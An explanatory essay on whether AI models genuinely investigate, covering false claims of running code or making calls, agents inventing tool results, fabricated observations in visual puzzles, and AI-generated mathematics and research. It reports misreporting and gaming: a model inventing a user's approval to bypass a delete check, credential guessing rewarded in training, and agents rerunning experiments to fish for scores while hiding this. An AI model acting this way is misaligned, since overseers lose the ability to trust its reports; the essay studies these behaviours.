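The best-known case, now mainly of historical interest, involves an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The research organisation Transluce described it in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025. The model had no code tool in these tests, but it often claimed to have run programs. When a user asked for a large random prime number, it gave a number and described the program it had supposedly used to test it. The number wasn't prime, and the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

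Transluce also used automated agents to hold many similar conversations with several models. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed more often than its GPT models that they had used code.

According to OpenAI, the released o3 could browse the web and run Python as part of its reasoning. Users still caught it inventing other actions. Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects several of their complaints. One user wanted a place to eat oatmeal and was told that o3 had made multiple phone calls in eight seconds. When another user asked for the sources of a claim about scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. These anecdotes don't show how often the released model did this.

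### What system cards and outside tests measure now

Anthropic now measures false reports during training. For the September 2026 card, it used a classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final account contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many subtler ones, especially overstated results. The figures predate the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out in November.

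The September card also reports on about 4,100 simulated sessions for each model, in which one AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the result. One score, input hallucination, covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. Another covers claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on both. The scores are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that their absolute values are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios.

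Outside the simulations, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of its models and found a few invented observations. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's approval before deleting something, and it quoted the user as writing "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user never wrote. In another, it was counting consecutive alerts that no person had responded to, and it reset the count after claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!"

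How often a model misreports its work depends heavily on the test. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5, reports dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6% for that model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The second figure is about 140 times the rate at which Anthropic's classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 in training. The coding test probably put models in situations where an honest summary would have been awkward, and most training episodes don't. Users can't infer from either figure how often to expect a false summary in ordinary work.

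OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Testers who rely on that text to expose false reports may therefore catch fewer of them. The card also includes an internal test of hallucination, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about this test, not even the number of questions.

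When a tool doesn't return the result an agent expected, the agent sometimes makes one up. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on tasks that required a download, with the download tool made unavailable. Some agents invented the contents and saved them as a file instead of reporting the failure. A user who checked only that the file existed would miss this, but the log would show a failed download followed by the agent writing the file itself. yurukusa describes anecdotal user reports of Claude Opus 4.8 similarly inventing results for cancelled tool calls during ordinary work.

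### Invented evidence in visual puzzles

In a long visual task, a model may make up what it saw as well as what it did. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. Solving them takes spatial reasoning, such as working out where a falling crate will land. People solved 94.1% of them, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

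To find out what long reasoning contributes, the team studied 375 attempts, one per puzzle from each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. Of these, 293 failed. Claude Opus 5.5 read the full reasoning in each failed attempt and identified the wrong belief that decided the outcome. One of the researchers checked its labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92%. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

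| Failed attempts | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 293 | |
| Questioned the wrong belief at least once | 262 | 89% |
| Also reasoned out the correct solution | 58 | 22% |
| Then returned to the wrong belief | 36 | 62% |
| Also contained at least one invented observation | 31 | 86% |

Kimi K3's attempt at a crate puzzle was one of the 36. The model first predicted that the crate would land on a teal block, then calculated that it would land on a blue one, which was correct, and wrote "CONCLUSION FLIPS". But it then got the height of the blue block wrong, went back to the teal one and failed the puzzle.

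Qwen3.8-Max invented an observation in a maze. It reported a clear path between the start and one of the gems, but the picture shows an unbroken dark wall there. It looked again at the next screenshot and reported the same path.

The 86% figure doesn't establish Ding and colleagues' conclusion that the models' reasoning "hallucinates evidence to defend" a wrong belief. An attempt counts toward the figure if it contains an invented observation anywhere after the wrong belief formed, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged this separately from the decision to reject the correct solution. So at most 31 of the 36 rejections were based on an invented observation, and the true number could be much lower.

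The group also has only 36 attempts, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 94%, a range that includes the 74% for all 293 failures. Length may explain some of the remaining difference, because a longer attempt has more opportunities to include an invented observation. Among the longest quarter of each model's failed attempts, 85% contained at least one, almost the same as in the group of 36. The median failed attempt had 217 short passages of reasoning. If each passage had a 0.6% chance of containing an invented observation, about three quarters of attempts that long would contain at least one.

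"Invented" may also be too strong for many of these observations. Most commonly, the model looked again and repeated its first misreading, as in the maze. A model that misreads a wall once is likely to misread it again, without making anything up to defend its answer. The strongest models also had trouble reading the puzzles correctly. Perception errors caused 57% of the failures that the team labelled for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Even on tasks that showed a new screenshot after every action, perception errors caused 85 of 129 failures.

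Another common fault, found in 66% of the 293 failures, is closer to describing a step that never happened: the model relied on supposed experience of how such puzzles work. Qwen3.8-Max had to find three toys behind a cylinder and correctly suspected that a purple ball was on top of the cylinder. It then wrote "I've seen this CAPTCHA style", decided that the toys in these puzzles are never stacked, and selected the ball. The team's programs had generated the puzzles from scratch, so the model couldn't have seen this one, though it may have seen similar ones in training.

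### Causes that need no intent to deceive

Transluce suggested several reasons why o3 might describe actions it hadn't taken, and none of them requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. People often write that they ran a program and got a certain result, usually because they did. A model that has learned to write such text can produce the same sentence without running anything. This explanation doesn't easily account for why OpenAI's reasoning models made more false claims than its GPT models, since both presumably learned from a lot of similar text.

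Rewards might explain that difference. A reward for the right answer, like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, doesn't depend on whether the model describes its work truthfully. If a person or another model grades the answer, a claim to have tested it may make it more convincing. If this explanation is right, false reports should earn higher rewards than honest ones in some training tasks. Anthropic's classifier measured how often models misreported their work, but the published rates don't show whether those episodes earned higher rewards.

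Anthropic found that training had rewarded a different fault, guessing passwords. Some computer tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and models that guessed one received more reward. In a separate test later, Mythos 5.1 and every other production Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to guess credentials in every session. Without a comparison model trained on the same tasks except the faulty ones, this result can't prove that the reward caused the guessing, but it makes it more plausible that training rewards also cause false reports.

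A third possibility is that the model no longer has the reasoning the user asks about. OpenAI's reasoning models discarded the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked o3 how it had found a number, the model could see the number but not how it got there, so it may have written the most plausible account. Discarded reasoning can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, because nothing has been discarded yet. A tester with access to the full chain could ask the same follow-up question with and without the earlier reasoning in the model's context and compare the answers.

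The early o3 may also have learned to use tools in training and then acted as if it still had them when Transluce tested it without any. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the released model had Python and a browser and still claimed to have made phone calls, which neither tool could do.

Transluce offered these explanations as hypotheses and didn't test them. The experiment with the broken download tool tests what triggers a false report, not why a model learned to respond that way. To test a cause in training, researchers would have to train two copies of a model identically except for one factor, such as whether a grader compares the report with the log.

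Some cases do look deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to look for the factors of 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, without skipping steps. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model relied on quick checks, noticed that it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user it hadn't. They chose this example because it was so blatant, but the model frequently gave the same false assurance. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's internal activity, which is stronger evidence than a summary, found signs of "knowing fabrication". *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's article about false statements by agents, describes openly expressed intent to lie as rare. More often, it finds falsehoods that serve the agent's interests but may or may not be intentional.

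### Real work behind a false account

An agent that lies about one step may have carried out the others. The lighthouse agent could run both searches, subtract the right dates and then report a phone call it never made. The searches would still support its answer. Similarly, 31 of the failed CAPTCHA attempts contained both an invented observation and a correct solution that the model had supported with an observation or a calculation. An invented step is a reason to check the rest of the report, but it doesn't show that the model never investigated.

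The opposite mistake is to treat a logged action as proof that its result affected the agent's decision. If a developer trained agents to claim only what the log confirms, the agents might stop reporting tests they never ran without paying any more attention to the results of the tests they did run. An agent that refunds every claim under £100 could truthfully report that it had opened the order log, even though the log made no difference to its decision.

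## Does success on unsolved problems settle the question?

An agent can decide a refund correctly without using the order log, because a fixed rule may lead to the same decision. An unsolved mathematical problem allows fewer shortcuts. If nobody has written a proof, a model can't have memorised one in training. A model that is given only the problem and produces a valid proof must have found the proof while working on it. This argument depends only on the result, so it holds even if the chain of thought is hidden or misleading.

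The argument from success on unsolved problems requires that the proof was new, that no person supplied the main idea, and that the success wasn't a fluke. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem offers a chance to check all three conditions.

### Points exactly one unit apart

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

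Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, such as the point 3 across and 4 up. If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. The distance √325 is better still. Because 325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15², each point has 24 others at that distance, for about 12n pairs. Larger grids allow distances with even more neighbours, and the number of pairs grows like

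n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement, so that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. OpenAI's model disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, its proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

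The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. Some of these systems contain very many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a point gives another point, and when the proof keeps only one coordinate of each, the two points lie 1 unit apart in the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof that comes down to two bounds:

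Number of points ≤ Bᶠ

2 × number of unit distances ≥ Aᶠ

A and B stay the same as f grows. If A is larger than B, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(log A / log B), and that exponent stays above 1. The hard part is finding number systems with larger and larger f for which A stays above B. Number theorists had already built suitable ones, called infinite class field towers, for other purposes. In one explicit example from the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

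### What OpenAI published

The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians traced many of the ingredients to earlier work, but they identify letting f grow without limit as new in this setting. So the proof seems to have been new, and people seem to have chosen the problem and edited the proof, but not supplied the idea.

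The published chain of thought is weaker evidence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released it and that anyone could look at it. Quanta notes that the document is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced using Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output.

Arul Shankar, one of the nine, writes that most of the chain of thought consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached the crucial idea, which it then worked out methodically. In one passage, it considered number systems of very large degree and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

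This reads like an investigation, and it may well have been one. But editors who know how a proof ends can easily leave out the dead ends, which makes the search look more orderly than it was. Outsiders also can't delete the remark about number fields and restart the model, as researchers do with open-weight models. The model probably needed a long chain of thought, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which parts of it mattered.

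### How much was luck?

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems (these figures are invented). It will solve three on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is

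1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Someone who hears only about the three successes will greatly overestimate how reliable the model is. But even a 1% success rate would be remarkable. Almost all of the countless ways to combine known theorems fail, so a program that combined them at random would almost never produce a valid proof, no matter how many mathematicians checked its output. Even a model that usually fails must therefore narrow the search a great deal when it succeeds. The missing failures make it hard to judge how reliable such models are, but they don't explain how the model found the proof.

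### Known pieces in a new combination

Subbarao Kambhampati doesn't deny the achievement, and told Quanta Magazine that "We are in wondrous times". His hypothesis of approximate retrieval is that a model combines familiar pieces into a plausible result, which someone or something can then check. An essay from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives a similar account of the unit distance proof. It says that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one gave a counterexample.

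Much of the proof fits this description. Mathematicians had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and the method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used on a different problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth generalising the grid to other number systems, and also know enough class field theory to finish.

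But the combination was not obvious. Sawin shows that replacing the Gaussian integers with any single larger number system, and proceeding in the natural way, gives the same bound that Erdős found. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number systems of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can persist longer with such difficult approaches.

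Timothy Gowers proposes a rough measure of how much a proof requires beyond what experts already know:

Difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

Here k is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, and t is the time they would then need. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, because the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers notes that it should count for more if it surprises the experts. If they had given a counterexample only a 5% chance, say, the hint would count for log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Sawin supplied a further hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than the set for Guth and Katz's proof, which almost completely solved a related Erdős problem.

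He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. Still, he expects AI to soon solve many problems that people can't dismiss as easier than they looked.

### Does human discovery look any different?

Much of human mathematics can also be described as recombining known ideas and checking the result. If that doesn't count as discovery, a lot of admired human work doesn't either. Litt compares the unit distance proof with Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions. The MAA essay says that a graduate student who had done what the model did would now be a celebrity. Gowers would have recommended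 the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as was spent on the model's proof. Later work gives her view some support. Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques on another Erdős problem in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

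On this view, much of the model's contribution was choosing an unpopular approach, trying to disprove the conjecture. Making that choice is still a large part of investigating, and Bloom thinks most people who worked on the problem probably tried to prove the conjecture instead.

The recombination reply is more convincing as a limit on what the proof shows about other kinds of discovery. Bloom notes that the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools, though a proof of the conjecture would probably have required them. Litt says that well-known problems in his area usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. The unit distance proof shows that a model can combine existing ideas in an original way, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can build a theory or carry out research in which nobody can check the answer line by line.

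### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describe a test in which models had to invent a technique for improving another model after its initial training. The results were compared with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

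On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated near-identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. Suppose a method has no effect and its scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then average about 51.5, an apparent gain of 1.5 points. Both models recognised this problem in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

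Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. So even with the idea, the models had trouble making it work.

### Papers for the original authors to judge

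In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it started with. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the human papers then reviewed the results.

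The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents settled on a direction too early. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three approaches but committed to one after five hours. In the tables project, the agent tried and rejected six ideas for a detector within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". Each agent could also consult a reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper and never accepted a draft. The writing agents mostly responded by adding caveats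 and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the project.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results. The agents began with attractive claims and abandoned them when the experiments went badly. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught the error each time. The findings may differ because of the tasks, since the models Epoch AI tested had a numerical score to beat, but the two studies also used different models.

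Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A software fault also forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent most of its money trying out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same flaws.

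Both studies also set a high standard. SDPO and the two conference submissions were selected from human projects that succeeded, and most researchers given a week and the same question might not match them. This selection favors the humans, whereas in mathematics selection favors the models, because the public sees their successes and few of their failures.

### Later models on everyday research

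Kirgis and colleagues studied models that are no longer the newest. To support their finding that agents learn poorly from failure, they cite a complex board game at which models including Claude Opus 4.8 didn't improve even after 30 attempts. That evidence is out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

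Progress on open-ended work is less clear. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

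On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference can't easily improve a weak report by reviewing it, because it has trouble recognising a better one.

### When the investigator must judge its own evidence

The mathematical results and the research tests differ most in how an investigator finds out about a mistake. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that autonomous discovery becomes harder as feedback about mistakes becomes slower, costlier and less complete. It accepts that mathematics suits autonomous work better.

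| Task | What can reveal a mistake | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker, within seconds | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| New training method | A score after each training run | Whether a gain is real or due to chance |
| New material | A calculation that takes hours and gives only a proxy, or a synthesis that can take months | What the measurement means |
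| Open research question | Often nothing automatic | Whether the tests were strong enough to support the conclusion |

OpenAI's model had no proof checker on the unit distance problem, so it had to decide which ideas to pursue and which to drop. This is evidence that it could judge its own work. But a proof contains everything a careful reader needs to find an error by checking each line. An experiment on a poorly chosen dataset produces a number that looks like any other, so the investigator needs knowledge beyond the result to judge how far to trust it.

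The rejected detectors show why this matters. Suppose an idea has an even chance of working, and a small experiment would detect a working idea only 30% of the time and approve a useless one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea works is still

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

The chance would fall to about 10% with an experiment that detects 90% of working ideas. These figures are invented, but both human reviewers criticised the agents' choice of data and experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues say the tests that ended the agents' early hypotheses were underpowered.

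The May position paper attributes such problems partly to training data. It argues that agents lack the habit of asking what would show them wrong, and that scientific papers do little to teach this habit because they report conclusions and omit most failed attempts and abandoned ideas. The paper cites a 2016 study in which researchers trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failures from a chemistry laboratory. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. In the labelled transcripts, scientific agents often left contradictions unresolved, which also fits the argument.

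The paper also predicts that models will favour the consensus in their training data, but on the unit distance problem the model spent most of its effort trying to overturn a consensus. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their first ideas too easily, after weak tests, rather than clinging to them. They then failed to question the negative conclusion that remained. On the detector project, the agent's own reviewer wrote that negative results from six hand-designed statistics did not establish that no advantage existed. Nguyen later wrote something similar. The agent submitted its paper anyway, with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent.
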